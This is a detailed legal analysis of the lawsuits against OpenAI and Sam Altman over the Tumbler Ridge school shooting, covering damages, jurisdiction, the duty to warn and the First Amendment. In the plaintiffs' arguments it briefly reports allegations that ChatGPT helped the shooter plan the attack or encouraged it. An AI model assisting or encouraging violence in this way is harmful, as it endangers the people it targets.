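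It is not the largest in Canadian history, contrary to the law firm's claim. In 2015 a Quebec judge ordered tobacco companies to pay about $131 million in punitive damages in a class action, and the province's appeal court largely upheld the judgment. Rice told Global News, about condemning and deterring corporate misconduct, that "a Canadian court can't do that for a company of this size". The Quebec case weakens that argument, though it does not suggest that one injured child in British Columbia could expect such a sum, because it involved huge numbers of smokers and Quebec's own statutes.

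In California, the plaintiffs must prove "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities. When the defendant is a company, they must also show that an officer, director or senior manager was responsible for the misconduct or approved it. An honest mistake by a reviewer would not be enough. The need to show senior involvement is one reason the complaint concentrates on OpenAI's leaders.

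American awards have limits too. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and that the two sums should perhaps be equal when the compensation is large. To keep a total of US$1 billion, Maya would need at least US$100 million in compensation at a nine-to-one ratio, or US$500 million if the court required equal sums.

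Edelson said he expects to ask a jury for US$1 billion. He used Maya's injuries to explain the figure, but did not make clear whether he meant her case alone or all seven. According to CFJC Today, he conceded that the sum would not make "a big dent" in OpenAI's finances. It would be about 0.12 percent of the US$852 billion at which investors had recently valued the company.

A jury would have more freedom to set damages in California than in British Columbia. All seven complaints request jury trials, which the lawyers said in April they expected in 2027. In US federal court, the constitution protects the right to a jury in most claims for damages. A plaintiff in British Columbia can also ask for a jury, but a judge can refuse if the evidence is too complicated, and must reduce any award for pain and suffering that exceeds the cap. Christopher Robinette, a law professor in Los Angeles, told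 the Canadian Press that California caps damages for wrongful death only in medical malpractice cases. The same is broadly true of injury claims like Maya's.

But suing in California does not guarantee that its rules on damages will apply. The judge must first decide which place's law governs each disputed issue. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), California's highest court refused to apply Mexico's cap on damages to a claim by the family of a Mexican man killed in a California car accident. It reasoned that Mexico had no interest in protecting Californian defendants from Mexican residents. Maya's lawyers can argue that Canada likewise has no interest in protecting OpenAI from Canadian residents. But her injury happened in British Columbia, and in *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010) the same court gave much more weight to the place of injury. OpenAI has since argued that the cases raise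 important questions of B.C. law (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If the judge agrees, the Canadian cap could apply to Maya's case even in San Francisco.

### What Maya could claim

Canadian judges give the maximum award for pain, suffering and loss of enjoyment of life only to people with the worst injuries. A child with a severe brain injury and paralysis on one side could expect a sum at or near $470,000, even though she can now speak and live at home. California law sets no fixed limit on what a jury could award her for these losses.

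**Future care** could be the largest part of her compensation. It might cover therapists, equipment, changes to the family home and paid helpers for the rest of her life. In British Columbia, each item must be medically justified and reasonable in cost. The court then converts the yearly expense into a lump sum, using a discount rate of 2 percent to allow for the return she can earn by investing the money. At that rate, every $10,000 of yearly care over 60 years adds about $348,000. Care costing $13,500 a year would add as much as the cap on pain and suffering.

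**Lost earning capacity.** A judge would have to rely largely on average earnings. Some judges in British Columbia have started from men's averages when the injured child is a girl, because women's averages reflect past inequality. At the 1.5 percent discount rate for earnings, each $10,000 a year that she cannot earn between the ages of 20 and 65 is worth about $293,000 today, before the judge allows for the chance that she would at times have been out of work or ill.

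Canadian courts can compensate an injured person for unpaid care that relatives provide beyond what families ordinarily do. Edmonds's months at the hospital might qualify even if her own claim for trauma fails. Maya would receive the money as part of her award and hold it in trust for her mother.

Punitive damages depend on what OpenAI's leaders knew and why they acted as they did, rather than on how badly Maya was hurt. They are the part of the claim most likely to differ between Canada and the United States.

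Maya could be awarded many millions of dollars for her financial losses in either Canada or the United States. Her lawyers sued in California mainly to seek larger pain-and-suffering and punitive damages.

### Altman's apology

In a letter dated 24 April, five days before the California suits, Altman told the people of Tumbler Ridge he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not reported the account to the police. He wrote in the letter, which Eby also shared, that words could never be enough but that he believed an apology was necessary. He promised to keep working with "all levels of government" to prevent another attack, according to OPB's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

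Edmonds rejected Sam Altman's apology letter in a statement through her lawyers. "Tumbler Ridge sees your 'apology,' Sam," she wrote. "We do not accept it." She called the letter "empty, soulless" and asked whether he had used ChatGPT to draft it. She accused OpenAI of playing "a game of chance with our community" that only the town could lose. She also said that a simple phone call could have prevented the shooting, which the family would have to prove to establish causation.

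The change of court may make the letter more useful to her. Under British Columbia's Apology Act, nobody can use an apology as evidence of fault in a civil case, even if it includes an admission. US federal courts have no such general rule, and they normally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own words against him. Since Altman is now a defendant, the family's lawyers could try to put his letter before a jury. It would probably not prove much by itself. Altman regretted OpenAI's failure to call the police, a failure the company had already acknowledged, but he did not write that the law required it to call or that a call would have saved anyone.

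## April to September 2026: the other victims, the province and the school district

The family's California suit was one of seven filed on 29 April. Thirty more people who had been at the school sued in September, and the government of British Columbia sued less than three weeks later. The local school district has also sued.

| Date (2026) | Court | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Main claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
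| 9 March | Supreme Court of British Columbia | Cia Edmonds, Maya and Dahlia Gebala | Five OpenAI companies | Negligence, including careless design and failure to warn |
| 29 April | US federal court, San Francisco | Seven suits: Maya and Edmonds in one, families of other victims in the rest | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Negligence, wrongful death, product liability, aiding and abetting, unfair competition |
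| 2 September | Same | Thirty suits: students, teachers and a principal | OpenAI and Altman | Similar to April, plus the allegation that public-relations executives overrode the safety team |
| 21 September | Same | Province of British Columbia | OpenAI | Negligent failure to alert police; inadequate protections despite assurances of safety |
| By the autumn | Apparently the same | The school district | OpenAI | Few details reported |

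There were 37 suits on 2 September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. By November, news coverage put the number in California at 41. Adding the suits by the province and the school district to the 37 makes 39. The other two may be later claims by individuals. If the November figure left out the two public bodies, there would be four such claims.

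The B.C. claim appears to be the only suit over the shooting filed against OpenAI in a Canadian court. No suit against the police, a health authority or the school district has appeared in the news coverage, although a claim can sit in a court registry for months before a reporter notices it.

Some of those suits would be difficult or awkward to bring. School staff generally cannot sue their employer, because British Columbia's workers' compensation scheme replaces that right. A claim over the conduct of local RCMP officers would in practice be against the province, which is liable for their wrongs when they act as its provincial police. The province has publicly supported the victims' suits against OpenAI.

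### The families of those who died

Reports disagree about who the April plaintiffs were. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* lists the families of six people who died and one injured child. Q107's *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* lists five people killed and two injured. Tech Newsday's count is more likely, since six people died at the school and Maya would make seven. The law firm's description of the cases also includes the educational assistant, Shannda Aviugana-Durand, among the dead.

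The bereaved families have even more reason than Maya to prefer California. Under the province's Family Compensation Act, the death of a child generally brings far less compensation than the death of a parent who supported a family, as Lee (2026) explains in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*. The act mainly replaces lost financial support, and few parents rely on a 12-year-old for that. In California, parents can recover for the loss of a child's love and companionship, though not for grief.

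If a court ruled that B.C. law governs damages, Maya's claim for care would survive, but the parents of a child who died could lose most of the value of their case.

### The thirty witnesses

The September plaintiffs were at the school but are not among the two survivors known to have gunshot wounds. Their law firm described them as "injured and traumatized", and CFJC Today's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) includes several of their accounts. Deidre Rushlow, a Grade 7 teacher, had sent her students with her educational assistant to the library, where most of the shootings took place. A Grade 10 student hid in a storage closet where others had armed themselves with kitchen knives and tools. He watched a teacher perform CPR on a victim for 45 minutes and later had to step over a body to leave the building.

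Other plaintiffs include a teacher who was in a classroom with her own nephew, and siblings who each feared the other was dead.

These claims depend on the law of psychological injury, which is restrictive in California too. Under the rule that defeated the mother's claim in *Thing v. La Chusa*, a plaintiff must be a close relative of the person who was hurt and must have been present at the scene. Teachers and classmates who saw pupils die do not have that family relationship. Most of the thirty will therefore need to argue that OpenAI owed them a direct duty because the shooter endangered them too. That argument is easier for someone who was in the library than for someone who heard the shots from a distant room.

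OpenAI can also make a policy argument based on the number of witnesses. Judges hesitate to recognise a duty that would make a defendant liable to an unpredictable number of people, and a shooting in a larger school could have hundreds of witnesses. The plaintiffs can answer that the people inside one school on one afternoon are a limited group.

Besides compensation and punitive damages, the plaintiffs want the shooter's ChatGPT history and OpenAI's internal documents about its decision. They also want safety reforms at major online platforms and mandatory reporting of foreseeable violence. A court could order OpenAI to change some of its practices but could not use these cases to impose a reporting law on companies that are not defendants.

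The plaintiffs' public statements went beyond the evidence then available. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) summarised the complaints as alleging that OpenAI knew Van Rootselaar was planning "the attack". Bond quoted the investigators' narrower conclusion that there was a credible threat, which had already been alleged in April.

John Rice, the families' Canadian lawyer, said OpenAI's staff had identified a credible threat of *imminent* violence, which would meet both parts of the company's test for calling the police. He based his view that the attack was predictable on "what we understand the shooter to have discussed with ChatGPT". This wording suggests he had heard something about the conversations but not read them. His clients were still asking for the records.

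### Who overruled the investigators

In April, the plaintiffs blamed OpenAI's leadership in general for the decision not to call the police. In September, they named Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a veteran political strategist. His team handles public relations, public policy and political relationships. The plaintiffs allege that this team overruled the investigators, and that Lehane and Altman approve decisions about police referrals.

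In the most detailed version that Bond reported, Rushlow alleges in her complaint that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman "ratified" it. She alleges this "on information and belief", a phrase American lawyers use for something their client believes but does not know first-hand. Lehane is not a defendant.

If the allegation is true, it would help the plaintiffs by connecting Altman to the decision, which the April complaints did only vaguely. It would also support punitive damages, because it would mean a senior executive put the company's image ahead of a warning from its own specialists.

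Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied the same day in an email to Bond and a social media post. He denied that Lehane took part in the original referral decision, and said the investigators do not report to Lehane "in any way". He also denied that politics or public relations played a part, or that the people making these decisions fail to prioritise safety. He accused one of the lawyers suing OpenAI of making false claims about the teams and individuals who had not been involved.

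According to Kwon, the Intelligence and Investigations team and the legal department report to him. They look for warning signs of serious violence while trying to protect users' privacy, and they consult experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement about policy. Automated systems leave the hardest cases to people, who follow standards intended to limit their discretion. Kwon acknowledged that their judgment is "not infallible". He said that he thought about the victims every day and that OpenAI would continue to engage with the litigation in good faith.

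One sentence of his statement has appeared in two versions. Bond quoted him as saying that the teams "work hard to define standards", while CFJC Today reported that they use "hard-to-define standards". The second version would be a damaging admission that the rules were vague, but it is probably a copying error, because it fits badly with his claim that the standards minimise discretion.

OpenAI has the stronger position for now on Lehane's personal role. Kwon's denial is specific enough that emails could disprove it, whereas the plaintiffs have qualified their allegation and published no evidence for it. The suspicion may have arisen because Ann O'Leary, the vice-president of global policy, explained the decision to the Canadian government, but her explaining it eight months later does not show that policy staff made it.

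Kwon put the responsible teams in his own part of the company. Despite the denial, the plaintiffs could still pursue punitive damages, without proving anything about Lehane, if Kwon or another senior executive knowingly approved a decision to ignore a serious warning.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, made a broader criticism to Bond. He said AI companies were the only ones examining their own safety systems, and that they also profited from them. His objection would apply whether Lehane, Kwon or somebody else made the June 2025 decision. The source doesn't indicate that he had first-hand knowledge of that decision, so he may not be able to help settle who made it.

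### The failed mediation

On 3 September, the day after the thirty suits were filed, Premier David Eby said they resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation. He called this inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). He urged Altman "to be good to his word" and settle matters so that the plaintiffs would not have to relive the shooting. Eby also said the province intended to join the litigation if it could without obstructing the families.

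OpenAI did not immediately respond to Eby. In his post about the lawsuits, Kwon promised to engage in good faith, but the published excerpts do not mention mediation. The only detailed account therefore comes from Eby, who was preparing to sue the company, and he did not say who took part, what anyone offered or when the talks ended.

In mediation, a neutral person helps the two sides look for a settlement, and either side can normally leave without one. California law keeps most of what people say there confidential, which may limit OpenAI's ability to answer Eby and makes the talks almost useless as evidence that the company was negligent.

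OpenAI may have wanted a ruling on where the cases should be heard before it agreed to pay. On the day of the new filings, MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reported that the company was asking the judge to send the litigation to Canada. Many of the claims would be worth much less there, so OpenAI had a financial reason not to settle for what they might be worth in California. This is only an inference, but it would explain the timing even if OpenAI had negotiated in good faith.

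### What the province can sue for

Soon after the families sued, Attorney General Niki Sharma said provincial officials were contacting their lawyers to see whether the province could support the families, according to CJDC-TV's *Premier promises Tumbler Ridge answers as OpenAI lawsuits depict shootings and victims*. In a July news release, the Government of British Columbia (2026) announced that it had hired CFM Lawyers in Vancouver and Stranch, Jennings & Garvey in California to pursue a separate case. In a statement on the September suits, the Government of British Columbia (2026) complained that the commitments made by Altman and O'Leary had "yet to be matched by meaningful action".

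Sharma announced on 21 September that the province had sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a recommendation to contact the RCMP, and that one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). It also alleges that OpenAI "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe" although its protections for minors and the public were inadequate and unenforced. Sharma said the province chose California because OpenAI made its decision there.

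Lee describes the suit as an attempt to recover the province's own costs rather than damages for grief. Of these costs, the government has emphasised a new school most. Demolition of the old one began in the summer, and officials said any money from the lawsuit would support the community, including building the new school. A headline carried by CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, put joint federal and provincial spending on a new school and health centre at $200 million. The province's own loss on the school must be smaller, because that figure includes the health centre and federal money.

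The school is an unusual loss because the shooting left the building physically usable. OpenAI could therefore argue that demolishing it was the government's choice. The province can answer that nobody could reasonably expect children to go back to classes there. Officials in Newtown, Connecticut, tore down Sandy Hook Elementary School after the 2012 shooting there.

American courts often refuse to let a government charge a wrongdoer for taxpayer-funded services. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that an Arizona city could not recover the cost of an emergency evacuation after a train derailed. California courts have applied a similar rule. The rule would be a serious obstacle to recovering the cost of police or emergency workers, but it applies less clearly to the cost of a new building.

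British Columbia law may be more favourable to the province. In *British Columbia v. Canadian Forest Products* (2004), the province recovered from a logging company the cost of fighting a 1992 forest fire and restoring the land, though most of its further claims failed. The province also has its statutory claim to the cost of treating the injured. It might therefore want the judge to apply some B.C. law, while the victims want California's rules on damages.

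Sharma has compared the case with the province's litigation against opioid manufacturers, and her ministry has cited its tobacco cases. But in those cases, the legislature had passed special laws that let the province sue directly for health costs and use statistics to prove them. The province has no such law for chatbots. In 2024 the government introduced a broader bill on recovering the costs of harmful products, including social media, but put it on hold within weeks.

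Foreign governments have sued American companies in US courts before, and some have lost. Canada sued the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds over cigarette smuggling, seeking lost taxes and police costs. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 2001 because American courts generally don't enforce another country's tax laws. In 2025 the US Supreme Court ended Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers over cartel violence, mainly because a federal statute protects the gun industry. Neither ruling directly blocks British Columbia, since it isn't trying to collect taxes and that statute doesn't protect AI companies.

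The allegation about safety claims has a different weakness. A plaintiff who alleges misleading assurances usually has to show that somebody relied on them and was harmed as a result. The province would have difficulty showing that OpenAI's marketing persuaded it to do anything, and it would still have to connect the assurances to the shooting.

#### The withheld conversations

Sharma said that the province had asked OpenAI for the shooter's chat history and that the company had refused. "We should all be asking them why," she told reporters. In its brief response to the suit, OpenAI expressed sympathy and promised to cooperate with governments and police, but did not explain the refusal.

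A company might refuse for ordinary reasons. OpenAI had already given account information to the police, who were conducting a murder investigation, and the attorney general's office might become its opponent in a lawsuit. US law also restricts when some communications companies can voluntarily disclose their users' messages, although how far those restrictions apply to chatbots is unsettled. Now that the province has sued, it can ask the court to order disclosure, and a dispute over the records has since reached the judge.

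The refusal does not by itself entitle the province to damages, and it makes some of the province's public statements harder to support. In July and September, the government referred to "explicit, flagged threats" on ChatGPT. OpenAI has acknowledged that its systems flagged the account, but the public record does not show that the user made an explicit threat, and Sharma said the province had not obtained the conversations.

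Suing will also require the province to disclose relevant documents, and OpenAI may seek records about policing, firearms and mental-health care. Because the province is responsible for local RCMP officers' conduct, OpenAI could argue that the province shares the blame for the shooting.

### The school district's position

Boards of education in British Columbia own their school buildings, but the province pays for most major construction, so the school district and the province may both have claims involving the same school. A court could let each recover its own spending, but it should not make OpenAI pay twice for one building. The district could also claim for temporary classrooms, counselling or replacement staff if it paid for them itself.

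In 2024 a judge in the same federal court allowed American school districts to proceed with much of their negligence case against social media companies, including claims for the cost of dealing with students' mental-health problems. Those districts allege that the platforms' addictive design harmed large numbers of their students. The Tumbler Ridge case concerns one former student who used a chatbot and then attacked other people, so the district's losses are easier to explain but harder to connect to the product.

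## September to November 2026: OpenAI asks for dismissal

OpenAI has twice asked the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits. In September it argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. On 18 November it argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution protects conversations with a chatbot. McIntyre reported the next day that the company wants all 41 suits dismissed. News coverage up to early December mentions no ruling on either request.

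If the court dismisses the case because it was filed in the wrong place, the plaintiffs can sue again in Canada. But if a final judgment says that OpenAI did them no legal wrong, a British Columbia judge would probably refuse to reopen the question, because Canadian courts generally respect a foreign court's final judgment between the same parties. The San Francisco judge may consider location first and, if OpenAI wins on that, not rule on its other arguments.

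### How a US court declines a case

Under forum non conveniens, a federal judge can dismiss a lawsuit so that the plaintiffs can file it in another country, because the judge cannot transfer it there. The defendant has to show that an adequate court is available elsewhere, and that private and public interests, on balance, clearly favour that court. Private interests are mostly practical, such as where the witnesses live, whether a court can compel them to testify and what a trial would cost. Public interests include which community has the greater stake in the dispute and whether the judge would have to apply unfamiliar foreign law.

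The leading case, *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), resembles this one. A small plane crashed in Scotland, killing six people. The representative of the dead passengers' estates sued the American makers of the plane and its propeller in the United States, and admitted doing so because American law was more generous. The US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal. It held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American's choice of a court at home. It also held that courts should give little weight to the foreign law being less generous, unless the remedy abroad is so poor that it amounts to no remedy.

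Both points help OpenAI, since the Tumbler Ridge families live in Canada and their lawyers openly gave financial reasons for leaving the Canadian courts. But the federal appeals court that covers California has warned judges against dismissing such cases too readily. In *Ravelo Monegro v. Rosa* (2000), young Dominican baseball players sued the San Francisco Giants and a team scout whom they accused of sexual abuse. A judge in San Francisco dismissed the case so that it could be heard in the Dominican Republic, but the appeals court reinstated it. The appeals court said that judges should give a foreign plaintiff's choice of court less deference, but must still give it some.

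### Whether the evidence is in California or British Columbia

OpenAI argued that the victims, police officers, school officials and mental-health providers are all in British Columbia, as is much of the evidence about causation. In the motion, as summarised by MLex, the company said a California court cannot subpoena witnesses there. It added that the lawsuits would overlap with "Canada's ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices". In another passage, which Weichel quoted, OpenAI listed policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools among the subjects that B.C. courts and jurors should assess.

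The individual plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account was based in California, according to McIntyre.

Both descriptions can be accurate because the two sides are talking about different parts of the trial. Most of the witnesses on breach, who know what OpenAI's staff read in June 2025 and why nobody called the police, are in California. The witnesses on causation, who could explain what the police would have done with a warning, are in British Columbia.

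OpenAI's point about subpoenas is valid but limited. In *Carijano v. Occidental Petroleum* (2011), a case about pollution in the Peruvian Amazon, the same appeals court held that judges should consider whether foreign witnesses would refuse to come, not just whether a court could force them to. Many of the B.C. witnesses are plaintiffs and will have to cooperate, but police officers and doctors might not. A US judge can ask a court in British Columbia to order their testimony, and Canadian courts often agree, though this takes time and the jury may see a recording instead of live testimony.

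OpenAI has a better argument about shared blame. If it thinks the police or a health authority could have prevented the attack, it can bring them into a B.C. lawsuit as third parties. In San Francisco, it would face the immunity that US law gives foreign governments. Similarly, the manufacturers in *Piper* could not bring the plane's Scottish operators into an American trial, and the US Supreme Court counted that difficulty in favour of dismissal.

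British Columbia's own suit weakens this argument. A foreign government that sues in a US court loses its immunity from counterclaims about the same events, so OpenAI could raise the conduct of local police against the province there. It is also odd for OpenAI to tell a US judge that British Columbia has the greater interest in hearing these cases at home when its own government has chosen California. OpenAI can answer that a government looking for the best place to recover its money doesn't speak for the province's courts or for everyone who lives there.

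California's interest is also more specific than OpenAI suggests, because the state regulates chatbots in particular. In October 2025 it enacted rules that, among other things, require chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The rules do not deal with users who threaten other people.

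The result is hard to predict because a judge has wide discretion in weighing all this. The judge will probably keep the cases if the main issue seems to be a decision made in San Francisco, but OpenAI has a good chance of dismissal if it seems to be why nobody in British Columbia stopped a disturbed teenager.

### What B.C. law pays for a death

The plaintiffs also argued that under B.C. law, some bereaved families could recover little more than funeral costs. This is roughly accurate for parents whose child has died.

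At common law, relatives could not sue over a death. Britain changed this by statute in 1846, and British Columbia's Family Compensation Act descends from that statute. English judges decided in 1852 that the British statute covered financial losses but not grief, and courts in British Columbia still interpret the province's act in much the same way.

Only a spouse, parent or child of the dead person can benefit, so brothers and sisters get nothing. Grandparents and step-parents count as parents under the act. These relatives can recover funeral expenses, the income the dead person would have shared with them and the value of household work. A child who loses a parent can also claim for lost guidance.

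The parents of a 12-year-old can claim funeral costs and perhaps a modest sum for the help their child might have given them in old age. But Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, could claim for her lost earnings and her work at home.

The dead person's estate can bring a separate claim but cannot recover damages for pain and suffering or future earnings. Parents may also sue for their own psychological injuries, but strict rules apply if they learned of the death afterwards.

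Other provinces are less harsh. Alberta law gives bereaved parents a fixed sum of about $82,000 between them without requiring proof of financial loss, and Ontario law compensates relatives for lost companionship. Advocates have asked successive B.C. governments to change the law for years. The legislature could do so now and, with clear wording, apply the change to earlier deaths. That would remove one of the families' reasons for suing in California.

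The argument about low compensation is legally weaker than it sounds. In *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001), people injured in a plane crash in New Zealand and relatives of those who died sued the manufacturers in Arizona. New Zealand bars most lawsuits over accidental injury and pays people through a public no-fault scheme instead. The appeals court held that New Zealand was an adequate alternative even though the plaintiffs could not bring their lawsuit there, so British Columbia is almost certainly adequate too.

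The families' fear is nonetheless well founded. Canadian courts normally apply the law of the place where an injury happened, so a Vancouver court would almost certainly apply both the Family Compensation Act and the cap on damages for pain and suffering. A California judge might or might not apply B.C. law. If OpenAI wins the dispute over location, that would therefore settle much of the dispute over damages in its favour.

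### What a dismissal would mean for the B.C. claim

Edmonds and her daughters filed a claim in March. If their lawyers did withdraw that claim, a win for OpenAI would not revive it. The family would have to file a new notice of civil claim, which could repeat most of the old allegations and add what their lawyers have learned since. Dahlia could rejoin the case.

They could first appeal the dismissal. If the judge refused to dismiss, OpenAI could not normally appeal right away, so it would probably have to defend the case in California through a trial or until a settlement.

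US judges often attach conditions when they send a case abroad. In *Carijano*, the appeals court faulted a judge for dismissing the claims without any. Four would matter here:

- **Jurisdiction.** OpenAI would accept the authority of the B.C. court and not argue later that the case belonged in the United States.
- **Deadlines.** OpenAI would not rely on time limits that ran out while the California cases were pending. An appeal could outlast Edmonds's deadline in early 2028.
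- **Evidence.** OpenAI would produce its documents and make its employees available.
- **Payment.** OpenAI would pay any final Canadian judgment.

The condition on evidence could matter most to the plaintiffs. In a B.C. lawsuit, a party can normally question one representative of a company before trial, for up to seven hours. In US federal court, each side can ordinarily question ten witnesses for a day each. Edmonds's lawyers will want to question the reviewers, their managers and the executives who made the decision. Without a condition, they might be able to question only one of them, though a B.C. judge can allow more. The family could also ask a US federal court to order people in California to give evidence for the B.C. lawsuit.

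### The copyright case in Ontario

OpenAI argued in a US court that Canadian plaintiffs should sue in Canada, while arguing in Canadian courts that a group of Canadian news publishers should sue it in the United States. The publishers had sued OpenAI in Ontario in 2024, and in November 2025 a judge there allowed their copyright case to proceed. Ontario's Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). OpenAI filed its motion about duty and free speech in San Francisco five days later.

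The Ontario case raised a question of jurisdiction that does not arise in California, because OpenAI is based in San Francisco. A Canadian court can judge a foreign company only if the dispute has a real connection to the province. The first judge found one because OpenAI collected data from Canadian websites, advertised in Ontario and had contracts with customers there, as the publishers' lawyers explain in Lenczner Slaght's *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025). Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, criticised the judge for relying on purely virtual activity without discussing Supreme Court of Canada decisions that he reads as requiring a physical presence.

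The judge in Ontario then considered forum non conveniens. In Canada, a defendant must show that another court is "clearly more appropriate". OpenAI failed to show this, and the judge thought the factors favoured Ontario.

OpenAI's two positions do not contradict each other in law, because they concern different disputes. A company can reasonably argue that a case about training software belongs where it built the software, and that a case about a shooting belongs where the shooting happened. US courts sometimes hold a party to a position it took in earlier litigation, but usually only if it won on that position, and OpenAI lost in Ontario.

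OpenAI's reasoning in the two cases is harder to reconcile. In Ontario, it relied on the territorial limits of Canadian copyright law, so it mattered where the company had acted. In San Francisco, the plaintiffs stress where OpenAI acted, while OpenAI describes itself as one of many companies that "happen to be headquartered in the state". In both cases it has asked for the country whose law suits it better. American copyright law has a broad fair use defence that Canada lacks, and California has no equivalent of the cap in Canadian injury law. The plaintiffs are also choosing a court whose law suits them.

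Canadian courts have also accepted an argument much like OpenAI's. *Court of Appeal Summaries (April 6 – April 10)* (Polyzogopoulos, 2026) describes an Ontario ruling on alleged torture at a Tanzanian mine owned by a subsidiary of Barrick Gold, a Toronto company. The Court of Appeal agreed that the case should not proceed in Ontario, partly because key witnesses were in Tanzania and nobody could compel them to testify. But it also found that Ontario had little connection to the dispute, and California's connection to the Tumbler Ridge cases is stronger if people there decided not to call the police.

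The Ontario litigation could help either side in San Francisco. OpenAI can use it to show that Canadian courts are willing and able to hear a case against it. The plaintiffs can point out that OpenAI spent much of the Ontario case's first two years disputing whether a Canadian court could hear it, which is a good reason to insist on conditions for any dismissal.

### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

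If the cases stay in California and its law applies, the plaintiffs need a legal basis for claiming that OpenAI should have protected strangers. In a 29 October court filing that McIntyre described, Stacey based this claim on a California decision about psychotherapists and argued that ChatGPT had played a similar role for some users, including the shooter.

That decision is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two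 months later.

California's highest court ruled that her parents could sue because the relationship between therapist and patient was close enough to create a duty to protect a person the patient seriously threatened. As in the plaintiffs' account of OpenAI, a specialist recognised a danger and a superior blocked further action. One difference is that the Berkeley psychologist did call the police, though the court held that this might not have been enough.

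California's legislature narrowed the rule in 1985. A psychotherapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Under a 2013 amendment described by Lawfare, therapists meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lawfare counts 29 US states that impose a duty to warn or protect and another 17 that allow therapists to warn but don't require it.

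OpenAI answered on 18 November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. This is correct, and it probably rules out applying the statute directly. But the statute mainly protects therapists by limiting when they can be liable, and a company that is not a therapist does not get that protection. Stacey can argue that the judge should return to the reasoning in *Tarasoff*, which depended on the relationship and what the defendant knew, and treated a licence as only one sign of such a relationship.

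California courts have found similar duties outside therapy. In 2018 the state's highest court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students in class from foreseeable violence, after a student at the University of California, Los Angeles stabbed a classmate in a laboratory. That victim was the university's own student, but Maya was not OpenAI's customer, so her lawyers need to show that OpenAI's relationship with the shooter was close enough to create a duty to protect other people.

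*Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) is an even harder case for the plaintiffs. A county released a violent teenager who had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood, without saying which one. He killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had threatened a large group, not an identifiable person. As under Canadian law, much therefore depends on whether the Tumbler Ridge shooter wrote about a particular school.

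The plaintiffs can also argue that ChatGPT helped to create the danger by helping with the planning or by encouraging the shooter. In California, a defendant that helps to create a danger can owe a duty of care without having a special relationship with anyone. The "misfeasance" argument in the B.C. claim had the same purpose. A judge considering a motion to dismiss must generally accept plausible factual allegations, so the plaintiffs do not yet have to prove what ChatGPT wrote.

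California judges also weigh policy factors, including how much a duty would prevent future harm and what burden it would impose. Courts can use these factors to limit a duty, but since *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) they cannot use them alone to create one. The plaintiffs therefore cannot win just by showing that a phone call would have imposed little burden.

### Whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers

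The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting speech. Courts have applied it to private lawsuits since the 1960s because a court that orders someone to pay for what they said is using government power. OpenAI argues that "conversations with AI chatbots" deserve the same protection as books and video games.

Strong precedents support both analogies. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, holding that games communicate ideas just as books and films do. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. The federal appeals court for California refused to treat the book's contents as a defective product, and worried that liability would discourage people from publishing ideas.

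The same decision could also help the plaintiffs. The court distinguished the mushroom book from aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use charts as technical tools, like a compass. ChatGPT can work like a book or a tool, since it can discuss the history of school shootings or, allegedly, help a particular person prepare for one.

A book also has the same text for every reader. Its author cannot tailor the next page to a 17-year-old who describes gun violence. The plaintiffs can argue that because a chatbot does tailor its replies, they are closer to personal advice or assistance, which the law can regulate more easily than published opinion. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court in Virginia let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. But the publisher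 had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI has made no such concession.

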